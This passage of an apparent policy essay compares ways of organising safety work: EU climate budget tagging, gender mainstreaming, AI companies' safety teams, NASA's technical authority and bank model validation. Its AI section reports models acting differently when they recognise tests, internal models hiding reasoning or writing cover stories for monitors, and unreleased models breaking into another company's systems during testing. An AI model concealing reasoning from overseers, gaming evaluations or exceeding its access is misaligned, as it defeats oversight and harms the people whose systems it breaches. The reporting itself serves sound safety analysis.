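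Farm funding made up more than 80% of the overstatement. Half of all reported climate spending was for agriculture, although farm emissions had not fallen since 2010. For example, the Commission counted €16.1 billion in payments to farmers in areas with poor natural conditions, which help keep farms going but don't directly address climate change.

The Commission counted another €17.5 billion as climate spending because farmers must follow certain rules, some of which protect the soil, to receive their full subsidy. It treated 20% of the relevant payments as dependent on these rules and applied the 40% coefficient, so 8% of the payments counted (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). Penalties for breaking the rules were well below 20%, farmers often received only a warning, and small farmers were exempt. The auditors judged the contribution to the climate negligible.

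The Commission also counted €28 billion in "greening" payments, meant to reward environmentally friendly farming. Studies found that these payments changed practices on only 2–5% of farmland because the requirements largely matched what farmers already did. Yet the auditors did not subtract this money, because the greening rules mention climate goals and so satisfied the Commission's method. Even the 13% figure therefore includes a lot of work that would have happened anyway.

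Individual projects sometimes show how loosely a label has been applied. The auditors sampled 17 projects from a programme for village renewal and basic rural services, which had a 40% coefficient. Ten were for local roads, and only two had a link to climate action.

The coefficients also depended on which fund paid. A €10 million railway upgrade counted as €10 million of climate spending under one EU transport fund but as €4 million under the funds for poorer regions. The transport fund's reported climate contribution rose from €11 billion to €21 billion after the Commission applied newer coefficients to the same projects it had already approved.

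The method did not count environmental harm. Modelling studies suggest that EU farm emissions would be 2.5–4.2% lower without direct payments to farmers, though farms outside the EU would then emit more. The French government does count harm in its own budget, and found that 6.6% of its spending helped the environment and 1.7% harmed it.

The 24% fall in EU emissions between 1990 and 2019 is weak evidence that the tagged spending worked. The Commission has reported that most national energy savings came from energy taxes and legal obligations to save energy, not from public investment.

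### The Commission's reply and the newer rules

In its published reply, *Dépenses climatiques du budget 2014-2020 de l'UE* (2022), the European Commission rejected the word "unreliable". It accepted that its figures were approximate, but argued that this is unavoidable when officials add up many programmes with different timetables, and that what matters is a clear and reasonable method. It considered the full coefficient for railways and power grids justified because clean energy and transport depend on them. It wrote that the lower coefficient for some railways had, if anything, understated climate spending. After correcting an error the auditors had found in its figures for the EU's social fund, it still put the total above 20%.

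The Commission has a point about railways, because experts can reasonably disagree about how much a new line helps the climate. Its reply is weaker on farming, which accounts for most of the disputed money. The Commission described greener rules for the future but gave little evidence that the old payments had changed what farmers did.

For 2021–2027, the EU raised its target to 30% and began basing the coefficients on a measure's expected effect, rather than mostly on what it was intended to do. The Commission gives the example of a cycle path, which now counts whatever its stated purpose because it replaces car journeys. Under the old method, it might have counted if the planners wrote that it was for the climate but not if they wrote that it was for public health.

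The change should make officials more consistent, but they can still count a cycle path that the city would have built without EU money. They also still choose the coefficient before anyone knows whether people have stopped driving. The European Court of Auditors concluded that some coefficients had improved but most of the problems remained. It also worried that the EU's new pandemic recovery fund, which had a 37% climate target, could pay countries for reaching milestones with no clear link to the climate.

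The Commission agreed to issue common guidelines, account for unspent money and develop a way to estimate the budget's effect on emissions. It refused to report spending that might harm the climate. In its view, the rule that EU spending must do no significant harm makes such reporting unnecessary, and the extra work would outweigh the benefit. The argument continued under the newer rules when the European Commission (2024) answered another audit, this time of green spending from the recovery fund, and referred back to its 2022 reply for a discussion of the coefficients.

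The newer rules have therefore fixed part of the inconsistency, but not the underlying fault that a programme can earn the label without changing anything. A company reporting its AI safety spending could easily make the same mistake.

### Gender mainstreaming and policy evaporation

Development agencies have been mainstreaming for longer than climate officials have. In 1997 the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted conclusions on making gender equality part of all the UN's policies and programmes. Agencies would consider how every road, school or irrigation scheme affected women and men, instead of funding only separate projects for women.

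Critics call what often happened next "policy evaporation". The goal is prominent in the agency's strategy but fades as the work moves towards the people it should help. An irrigation project might begin with a promise that women who farm will get a fair share of the water. The engineer who designs it, who has to deliver 40 kilometres of canal on time, just adds a paragraph about women to the proposal. The contractor never reads that paragraph, and the final report gives the length of the canal but not the women's share of the water.

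Evaluators at the African Development Bank examined this pattern in *Mainstreaming Gender Equality: A Road to Results or a Road to Nowhere?* (2011, final version 2012). They reviewed 26 evaluations that international agencies and donor governments had carried out between 1990 and 2010. They found that organisations lacked systems to hold staff accountable for gender equality or reward them for working on it, and that the results of mainstreaming were limited.

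The bank's 2014 action plan adopted the word "evaporation" and stated that it had affected "most, if not all, development organizations around the world". It attributed the problem to competing priorities among leaders, a lack of incentives and accountability, and too few resources. These causes match three of the signs of dilution fairly closely. Skill matches only partly, through resources, which an organisation needs to hire or train experts.

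The label also became looser. In a later review, the African Development Bank (2020) observed that a project could count as having mainstreamed gender even if its actions were nominal and led to no discernible change for women. A bank that counted such projects could report steady progress while its projects barely changed.

For an independent review for the United Nations (2023), reviewers spent nine months consulting more than 300 people and reading some 200 reports and evaluations. They listed five main obstacles to change in the UN, including uneven leadership and accountability, and the fact that mainstreaming "has proven to be an ineffective approach". These two obstacles are hard to separate, since mainstreaming would probably work better under leaders who insisted on it.

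### The part-time focal point

Agencies often rely on gender focal points, staff in ordinary departments who promote gender equality alongside their main job. They are the nearest equivalent to champions in software security, and the UN has decades of experience with them.

Reviews have repeatedly criticised the agencies' choice of focal points. UN Women's *UN SWAP 3.0* (2024), a framework that UN bodies use to assess their work on gender equality, acknowledges that focal points have often been the most junior women on the staff. A junior employee has little authority to tell a senior engineer to redesign a canal. UN Women adds that such appointments signal to everyone else that the organisation doesn't take the subject seriously.

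The framework now calls for focal points to be at grade P4 (a mid-level professional grade) or above, with written duties, adequate expertise and at least 20% of their working time for the role. UN Women advises managers to approve this time formally and consider the work in appraisals and promotions, which would reduce the pressure to neglect it.

The details are much less demanding. Once an organisation has one focal point at P4, the others can come from any professional grade. Focal points can also combine their hours to reach the 20%. If ten people share it equally, each has 2% of a 40-hour week, or 48 minutes. That's enough time to attend a meeting but not to read a long project proposal and argue for changes.

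Even a focal point who has a full day a week for the role may have little authority. The role is mostly to raise awareness and promote gender equality, and managers can decline the advice. At the UN's human rights office, "gender facilitators" assist the senior managers in charge of programmes and follow up on whether staff comply. The facilitators can't stop a project themselves, but they report to someone who can.

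Specialist units can be diluted too. Forty UN bodies reported having a gender unit in 2023, but UN Women warns that some have had to take on other subjects without more money or staff. In its resolution *Mainstreaming a gender perspective into all policies and programmes* (2024), the UN Economic and Social Council called for gender units to have dedicated resources that other themes don't dilute. A team of AI safety specialists could lose depth in the same way if its employer also made it responsible for privacy, copyright and environmental reporting.

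### Where mainstreaming worked

Some attempts have gone better. The UN's Peacebuilding Support Office, which funds projects in countries at risk of conflict, scored its projects for several years on how much they aimed to promote gender equality. Staff saw that too few had it as a specific objective, so the office launched an initiative to attract proposals that did. It later met its target and then exceeded it.

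The office had a measure that could show it was failing, and someone checked that measure. It also controlled money that applicants wanted, so it could change what they proposed without persuading every department. The target concerns what projects set out to do, so the office's success is in funding. UN Women doesn't report whether the projects made women safer or gave them more influence over peace agreements.

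The Evaluation Cooperation Group, through which development banks compare their evaluation methods, looked for results closer to people's lives when it compared several agencies' gender evaluations. It drew lessons from gains in human development, access to economic resources, and women's voice in decisions. These gains are easier to achieve in some projects than others. Staff on a school-building programme can count the girls who enrol, while a bank that advises a finance ministry on tax reform may struggle to find any effect on women.

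Reckien and colleagues suspect that mainstreaming in European city climate plans may also come only after a period of dedicated work, when staff already know the subject. They couldn't test this because they recorded just one plan for each city. Mainstreamed climate plans are relatively common in the UK and the Netherlands, which have a long history of environmental planning. Poland and Slovakia also have many mainstreamed adaptation plans, so a city doesn't have to be rich to try it.

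The EU had a similar experience with its funds for poorer regions. In 2007–2013 it tried to include the needs of cities throughout these funds, but the focus on cities blurred, so it gave urban development a significant budget of its own in the next period. It also promotes gender equality through both mainstreaming and specific measures for women. In these cases the remedy was to add dedicated funding or measures while keeping the mainstreaming, which also fits what the Peacebuilding Support Office did.

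### Spreading or underfunding

Defenders of mainstreaming can reasonably say that organisations have rarely funded it. The results of a focal point with 48 minutes a week are poor evidence of what a trained person with a full day could do. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same labour, for example four full-time specialists in one agency and 40 staff with 10% of their time in another, and compare the projects. None of these evaluations did this.

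Underfunding probably explains most of the lost effort and some of the lost skill. UN Women's main remedies are time, training and money, and the African Development Bank named insufficient resources as a cause. More money would do less for accountability, because an agency could double every focal point's hours and still have nobody who is responsible for a canal that leaves women without water.

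The EU stretched the climate label because it had promised to spend a set percentage of its budget on climate action and generous coefficients helped it reach that target, not because it was short of money. With a larger budget and the same percentage target, officials would have had more spending to label. The EU did save effort on checking. The Commission chose a simple method partly to spare national governments and farmers paperwork, and in 2016 the prospect of extra work led it to reject the auditors' advice to monitor results more closely.

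Spreading a concern also makes understaffing easier to hide. Suppose 100 employees each have a day a week for AI safety, the equivalent of 20 full-time posts. If their managers gradually let that day shrink to two hours of a 40-hour week, the company loses the equivalent of 15 posts, but no budget changes and nobody has to announce a cut. An executive who wanted to take 15 people from a specialist team of 20 would have to do so in full view of the company. An organisation that spreads a concern therefore has to record the hours people spend on it, because the loss won't show up in the payroll.

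## Specialist safety teams inside AI companies

When a company cuts a specialist team, outsiders usually find out. OpenAI closed three teams with safety-related work between May 2024 and February 2026, and each closure became public within weeks. The companies that build the most capable models still rely on such teams, because some of the work takes years to learn and some requires access to unreleased models.

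### What the specialists do

Some specialists, called interpretability researchers, study what happens inside a model. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and calculates its answer from them. The researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to an idea, such as deception, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the model's behaviour changes. In 2025 Anthropic used this method to check whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the patterns linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases.

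Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming a less reliable guide. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

Other specialists test new models for dangerous abilities. Some of these tests use versions that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, because a model that refuses may still have dangerous knowledge, and users may find a way around the refusal. The specialists give the model the software tools and repeated attempts that a determined attacker would have.

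Someone then has to judge how much the results prove. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks. If testers run 1,000 tasks, their chance of seeing this at least once is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under 10%. They would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. If customers run a million tasks a day, the harmful behaviour will occur about 100 times a day. An executive who reads that a model did nothing harmful in 1,000 tests needs a colleague who can explain how little that rules out. Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers.

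Only part of this work requires access to unreleased models.

| Task | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Test a new model for dangerous abilities before launch | The unreleased model, with and without its training to refuse |
| Find out whether training is teaching a model to cheat | Copies saved during training and records of what earned a reward |
| Monitor the agents a developer uses for its own research | The developer's internal logs |
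| Develop interpretability methods | Often just a model whose parameters anyone can download |
| Design tests and work out what their results prove | Usually just public models |
| Set limits on a customer's payment agent | The customer's own systems |

Developers have given some outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, early access to models, but the developer usually decides which models they see and for how long. Outsiders may therefore be unable to examine the models that most need testing. According to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing.

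Few people do any of this work full-time. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 1,100, of whom roughly 600 worked on technical problems and 500 on subjects such as policy. The count includes charities and universities as well as companies. McAleese had to guess the size of many teams, and the field has probably grown since. Still, the 130 firms in BSIMM14 had about 3,600 central software security specialists, more than three times as many.

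### OpenAI's closed teams

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to Website Planet's *OpenAI Dissolves Superalignment Team*, the company promised the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of its computing power. In its announcement, OpenAI offered only 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, so the team's share could shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised amount.

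OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told reporters that the team's work would be "more deeply integrated" with its research (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). The company said that moving the researchers into its wider research efforts would help it meet its safety goals (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*). Leike disagreed, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic to do similar work.

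The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's chief economist, and the company distributed the other members among its teams. Brundage arranged to hand some projects to a new team, Mission Alignment.

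Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that in early 2026 the company also closed Mission Alignment, moved its seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Any AGI Readiness project that Mission Alignment had taken over therefore needed a third team within about 16 months.

How much safety work the Mission Alignment team did is unclear. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a company description of a team that would keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Ftrain quotes another version of the same article, which describes a team that explained OpenAI's mission to the public and its own staff. If the second description is more accurate, closing the team probably only slightly reduced the company's ability to find hazards.

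OpenAI may have been integrating the Superalignment team's work, as it claimed. A safety researcher who sits with the people training the next model can change how they train it, while a separate team may see only the finished product. But the researcher also takes on their deadlines. The staff's new job titles don't show how much of the work continues, a problem that also arises with central banks that have no climate unit. OpenAI also lost both of the team's leaders, so whatever it integrated was less than the original team.

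*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a July 2026 memo that placed OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

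The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI says that these staff all report to Jain and that the Preparedness team still exists.

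Either way, OpenAI may have kept its depth in each subject, but hazards that cross subjects are harder to deal with. For example, a model might be only fairly good at breaking into computers and at working without supervision, but dangerous because it can do both. Jain could combine the separate findings, but ultimately reports to the executive who also runs research. The EU code expects an executive who doesn't run the risky business to monitor its risks. A head of research and safety therefore could not fill that role, although OpenAI may have given it to someone else.

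Since 2024, a safety and security committee of OpenAI's board has had the power to delay a release. The committee could overrule Glaese, but it depends on staff to report what they find.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also place most of their safety researchers in or near their research departments. The companies differ more in who approves a model.

Anthropic has separate research teams for alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend), interpretability, and testing models for dangerous abilities. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, created the post of responsible scaling officer, who approves important decisions about training and releasing models. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan had the seniority to stop a launch and understood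 the research, but he was not independent of it.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. In 2025, the company described a research group that studies the risks of future AI, in the same wider organisation as the staff who make current Gemini models safer. It also described a responsibility and safety council that reviews projects, and another council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, that concentrates on the risks of artificial general intelligence. A council can bring together people who understand security, law and research. But if it approves a dangerous model, its members can blame one another, whereas Anthropic has a publicly known officer who can be held responsible.

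The safety staff at both companies have specialist skill and access to unreleased models. It is harder to tell from an organisation chart whether they have authority. The best evidence would be a list of the launches they objected to, including which ones each company delayed or changed and which ones executives approved over their objections.

### Everyone's job at xAI

By February 2026, half of xAI's 12 founders had left. Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, was one of the last to go. In *X-odus*, Nolan (2026) calls the reasons for the departures unclear. Ba thanked Elon Musk in his farewell message, and Musk attributed some departures to a restructuring meant to help the company work faster.

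Two former employees gave The Verge a different explanation, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said many people had become disillusioned with the company's sexual content and lack of safety standards. The other said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," and claimed that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. Both were anonymous, and people who leave a company unhappily are not a fair sample of its staff.

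The harm to users is better established. In late 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, made sexual images of people without their consent, and the images filled X, xAI's social network. Governments in several countries began to investigate. xAI says it later changed Grok to block such images, though Nolan describes initial delays.

Musk answered the criticism by writing that everyone's job at xAI is safety. He said his other companies, Tesla and SpaceX, make safe cars and rockets without leaving safety to a separate department. He has a point, because a safety department without power can reassure outsiders while changing nothing. A carmaker's engineers also have to design the brakes to be safe, because an inspector can't add safety at the end.

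The comparison leaves out many specialists. SpaceX has had a vice president for build and flight reliability, and NASA spent years reviewing the company's Crew Dragon spacecraft before certifying it to carry astronauts in 2020. Tesla's cars must meet federal safety standards. In December 2023 the company recalled about two million of them in the United States to change their driver-assistance software after the road safety regulator investigated crashes. Everyone at these companies may well feel responsible for safety, but outsiders with engineering skill and legal powers also check the results. Early in 2026 no American regulator had a comparable duty to approve a chatbot before its release.

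An engineer who adds an image-editing feature to Grok also has a harder task than one who designs brakes. Brake engineers know roughly how brakes fail and have agreed tests for them. The engineer at xAI would have to imagine how millions of strangers might misuse the feature, while under pressure to launch it. In the multitask model, people neglect this kind of unmeasured work.

xAI has since hired people specifically for safety, but mostly for a different part of it. Its advertisement for a *Manager, Safety Operations* describes a team that acts against content that breaks the company's rules, handles appeals and labels data to train Grok. The advertisement mentions "minimizing existential risks", but experience of attacking models to find their weaknesses is only a preferred qualification. Such a team could help prevent another flood of abusive images. Testing a new model's ability to design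 a weapon would require different people.

Devin Kim, a former AI engineer at xAI, sued the company in a California court in June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim says he complained repeatedly to supervisors that xAI was neglecting Grok's safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. If a court finds these allegations true, they would be strong evidence that xAI had made its engineers responsible for safety without giving them the protection they needed to act on it.

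### Independent authority at NASA

A company's managers can overrule even excellent specialists, as NASA's did in 2003. During the space shuttle Columbia's launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to check for damage, but the flight's managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke apart on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

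In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation and culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without destroying one, so managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They should have required proof that Columbia was safe to return, but they required the engineers to prove that it was unsafe, which the engineers couldn't do without photographs.

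NASA already had safety specialists. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investigators recommended an independent safety office, and NASA created one at its headquarters. But the board found that the office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff, whose funding still came from the programmes and centres they were meant to check.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body that could grant exceptions to them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies, so that managers could not relabel foam strikes as routine, and would verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

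NASA adopted much of this but changed the design. In 2003 it opened an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests on any programme's problems. It then authorised named engineers to approve technical requirements on behalf of NASA's chief engineer rather than the shuttle's managers. From 2006 it replaced this system with one that runs through senior engineering, safety and medical staff at its centres, who have a separate line of appeal up to the head of the agency.

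The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam on part of the fuel tank could still break off. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They did not appeal further because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle were damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

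One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but his decision was much better than the one in 2003: the specialists stated their objection before the launch, the person who accepted the risk knew about it, and there was a plan to save the crew. Managers could still overrule the specialists, but the specialists' independence made it much harder to avoid hearing them.

An AI developer could copy the funding and the line of appeal fairly easily, but the technical requirements are harder to copy. NASA's engineers could compare the foam with a written rule that the fuel tank should not shed debris that could damage the shuttle. AI developers have thresholds for some dangerous abilities but no agreed standard for whether a model's goals are safe. An independent authority without requirements to enforce would often have only its own judgement to set against the executives'.

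### When colleagues leave safety to the specialists

A strong safety team can also make other staff less careful. For example, an engineer may isolate a test network less carefully because a safety team will check the model, even though nobody has asked that team to check the network. Free-riding theory predicts this effect when one group's work protects everyone, and experiments on bystanders suggest the same, but there is less evidence from AI companies.

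NASA's experience suggests that a developer can reduce the problem by requiring the people who build a model to make the case that it is safe, and asking the specialists to find faults in that case. The builders then have to think about hazards early, and can't treat a lack of objections as proof of safety. The specialists still need enough time to look for faults, or the exercise will produce long documents that nobody has properly challenged.

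Some employees outside safety teams plainly do still feel responsible. One of them caused the most public dispute of autumn 2026.

### Resignations in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he left the industry.

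Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon criticized the companies' safety work for being unable to withstand the pressure to compete, not for being fake. Researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop. He later told Time that colleagues had accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. Staff like these care about safety and haven't left it to someone else, but they don't believe they have the authority to change the company's course.

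Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The estimate is one person's judgement and can't be checked against past cases. His statement about the plan is stronger evidence, because he runs the team that would have to write it. The lack of a plan also limits what any reorganisation could achieve. If the specialists don't know how to make a future model safe, giving them more authority helps only if they can use it to stop or delay the model.

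David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety staff, resigned in early October. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and blamed the company's culture instead.

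OpenAI releases models, watches for problems and improves its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures will grow in scale as the systems become more capable. The approach has advantages for small hazards, because millions of users find problems that no tester would think of. It is much less suitable for grave hazards, because the company might not survive to learn from the failure.

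Robinson wanted AI developers to work like airlines or nuclear plants, with several layers of safeguards so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He traced the recent incidents to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". Although Robinson is a specialist, this is partly an argument for spreading competence, because a safety report can't make up for engineers who set up a test network in a hurry.

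OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny also relays the Journal's report and adds that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

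### Whether safety staff should leave

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to quit the leading companies in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company has to win because its rivals would be less careful.

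Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons" to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. Some tasks require that access. A tester who resigns can't examine the company's next model before release, and the replacement may be less willing to object. Mass departures would also remove many of the people who could warn regulators or the public of problems.

The case for leaving an AI company is stronger for safety staff whose warnings it ignores. Suppose an insider finds eight of ten serious hazards, but executives act on only two. An outsider with less access might find four, and prevent more harm if a regulator makes the company fix three of them. Without such a regulator, people who leave lose their access and gain no power to make the company act.

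Staff who leave can still do useful research, and interpretability in particular doesn't always need the newest model. Bengio advises these staff and also openly recruits them for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

Many of the people he addressed have similar worries. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources in November and found that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first. Two dozen sources can't show what share of the staff agrees, and worried employees are more likely to talk to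 a journalist. Still, Hubinger had said something similar under his own name.

One proposal was to keep future models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but fewer outsiders could find a model's faults. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Unlike a general assurance, Anthropic's delay is evidence that safety can affect a company's decisions. Neither reply shows whether the specialists could have insisted on a delay if the executives had disagreed.

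In late September, OpenAI also decided to scrap a model called Astra 6.1. Jasper Jackson argued in the publication Transformer that this looked like the right decision, but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. A company that makes such decisions itself can later choose to be less cautious.

Outside review would reduce that discretion. Japan Today reports that after a White House meeting in the autumn, AI executives promised to strengthen their internal controls and bring in outside analysts. They made this promise as an alternative to government rules, so they can withdraw it. Illinois went further in July 2026, when it adopted a law requiring large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this requirement as a first for an American state.

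An auditor could check whether a safety team has the staff, computing power and access that its employer promised, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for Superalignment. Annual audits are less suited to stopping a particular launch. Robinson oversaw reports on 12 launches in three and a half years, or more than three a year, so an annual audit would often come after a model was already in use.

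## AI risk staff in organisations that use AI

An audit of OpenAI would not show that one of its customers had let an AI agent change suppliers' bank details. Someone at the customer has to notice, and in many organisations that is nobody's job. Banks have long given similar work to specialists, because American regulators have expected them since 2011 to have independent staff check the models they use.

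### The argument for staff at every deployer

A cybersecurity practitioner argues in the 2026 essay *Don't just aim for frontier labs* that every organisation that deploys AI needs competent AI risk staff of its own. The essay rejects the "factory-gate fallacy", its term for the belief that a product's safety is settled once its maker has finished it.

Part of the argument comes from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents. She argues that complex systems often fail because their parts interact badly, even though each part works as designed. At the payment company, the model could read an invoice correctly and the bank could transfer the money as instructed, yet the money could go to a thief because nothing in between checks new bank details. The model's developer can't test the connection between the model and the bank because it doesn't exist until the company's engineer builds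 it.

Organisations also change after they install a system. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that pressure to save money and effort gradually moves working habits towards the limit of what is safe, usually without anyone deciding to take more risk. The finance manager who approves large payments might study each invoice in January, skim them by June and approve them in batches by autumn. Each shortcut seems reasonable because nothing has gone wrong yet. The developer has thousands of customers and can't see how that office's habits are changing.

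There is good reason to have someone on site who can recognise a hazard, but less reason to expect that person to stop colleagues from getting used to it, because a specialist on the company's payroll faces the same pressure as other employees. NASA had safety staff inside the shuttle programme while its managers were getting used to foam strikes.

The essay concedes that developers must control hazards that could kill great numbers of people, such as help with biological weapons, because no customer could undo the harm afterwards. These controls include training the model to refuse, testing it for dangerous abilities and running trial attacks on it before release. The author considers these hazards a small share of the total problem. They may be few, but a few grave hazards can outweigh many minor ones, so it doesn't follow that most of the money should go to deployers.

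The essay proposes basing staffing on how many people a system affects. A system that affects fewer than 1,000 people a week would need one part-time owner with the authority to halt it. Larger systems would need full-time staff, and those that affect more than a million people a week, or run critical infrastructure, would need fully independent validators and auditors. The number of people is a poor guide for the payment company, whose agent could empty the company's account overnight but would fall in the lowest tier if it dealt with only 300 suppliers.

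Another objection is that too few qualified people exist. The author replies that the shortage is of paid posts, and notes that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, accepts only about 4–7% of applicants. But rejected applicants may lack the skills, and many probably apply to several programmes. Applicants who wanted to study the inner workings of language models may also be poorly suited to checking a hospital's triage software.

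### What other industries distribute

The essay's main evidence is that nine safety-critical industries, including aviation and medical devices, already place safety competence in the organisations that use dangerous products. The industries differ greatly in who has that competence and what power comes with it.

| Industry | Who has competence at the user | What they can do | What happens before the product reaches them |
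|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Licensed pilots and mechanics, and a safety manager | Refuse to fly, or refuse to sign an aircraft back into service | Regulators certify the design |
| Nuclear power | Licensed reactor operators | Shut down the reactor | Regulators review the design |
| Medicines | Doctors and pharmacists | Report side effects and stop prescribing the drug | Companies run trials and regulators approve the drug |
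| Cars | Drivers and garages, who know little about the design | Stop using the car | Carmakers and suppliers do most of the safety engineering |
| Banking | Independent model validators | Restrict a model, if the bank gives them the power | The bank or a vendor tests it |
| Cybersecurity | Security teams and champions | Whatever the employer allows | Vendors test their own software |

Airlines and nuclear plants support a narrower conclusion than the essay draws. Both employ specialists at every site, and the law gives some of them personal duties and the power to stop work. Airlines also teach baggage handlers to report damage to an aircraft, but don't ask them to decide whether it can fly. Drug safety resembles a champion scheme, since many doctors report suspected side effects and a few specialists look for patterns in the reports. The car industry comes closer to supporting the case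 for keeping safety competence in specialist teams.

Of the six fields, cybersecurity is probably the most similar to AI, because almost every organisation uses software and can change how it is set up. It also gives its specialists the least legal power. The essay acknowledges that companies with one or more security specialists per 100 employees still get disappointing results.

The comparison overlooks the strict checks that aircraft, reactors and medicines must pass before regulators approve them for use. The operator's staff add to those checks, but most AI systems face no equivalent. A hospital that copied only the operator's part of aviation safety would have to find faults in its AI systems that, in an aircraft, the manufacturer and regulator would usually have removed.

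### How banks challenge a model

In April 2011, after a financial crisis in which many banks had relied on bad estimates of risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued guidance on managing the risks of using models. People in banking usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). A model here is a method that turns data into a numerical estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. A model can cause losses if it is wrong, or if it is sound but someone uses it for a purpose it doesn't suit.

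SR 11-7 divides the work on a model among three groups. Builders design and test the model. Validators, who generally don't build or use it and have no stake in the result, check it. Internal auditors then examine whether the whole process works. SR 11-7 also covers models that a bank buys, so the bank can't leave validation to the vendor.

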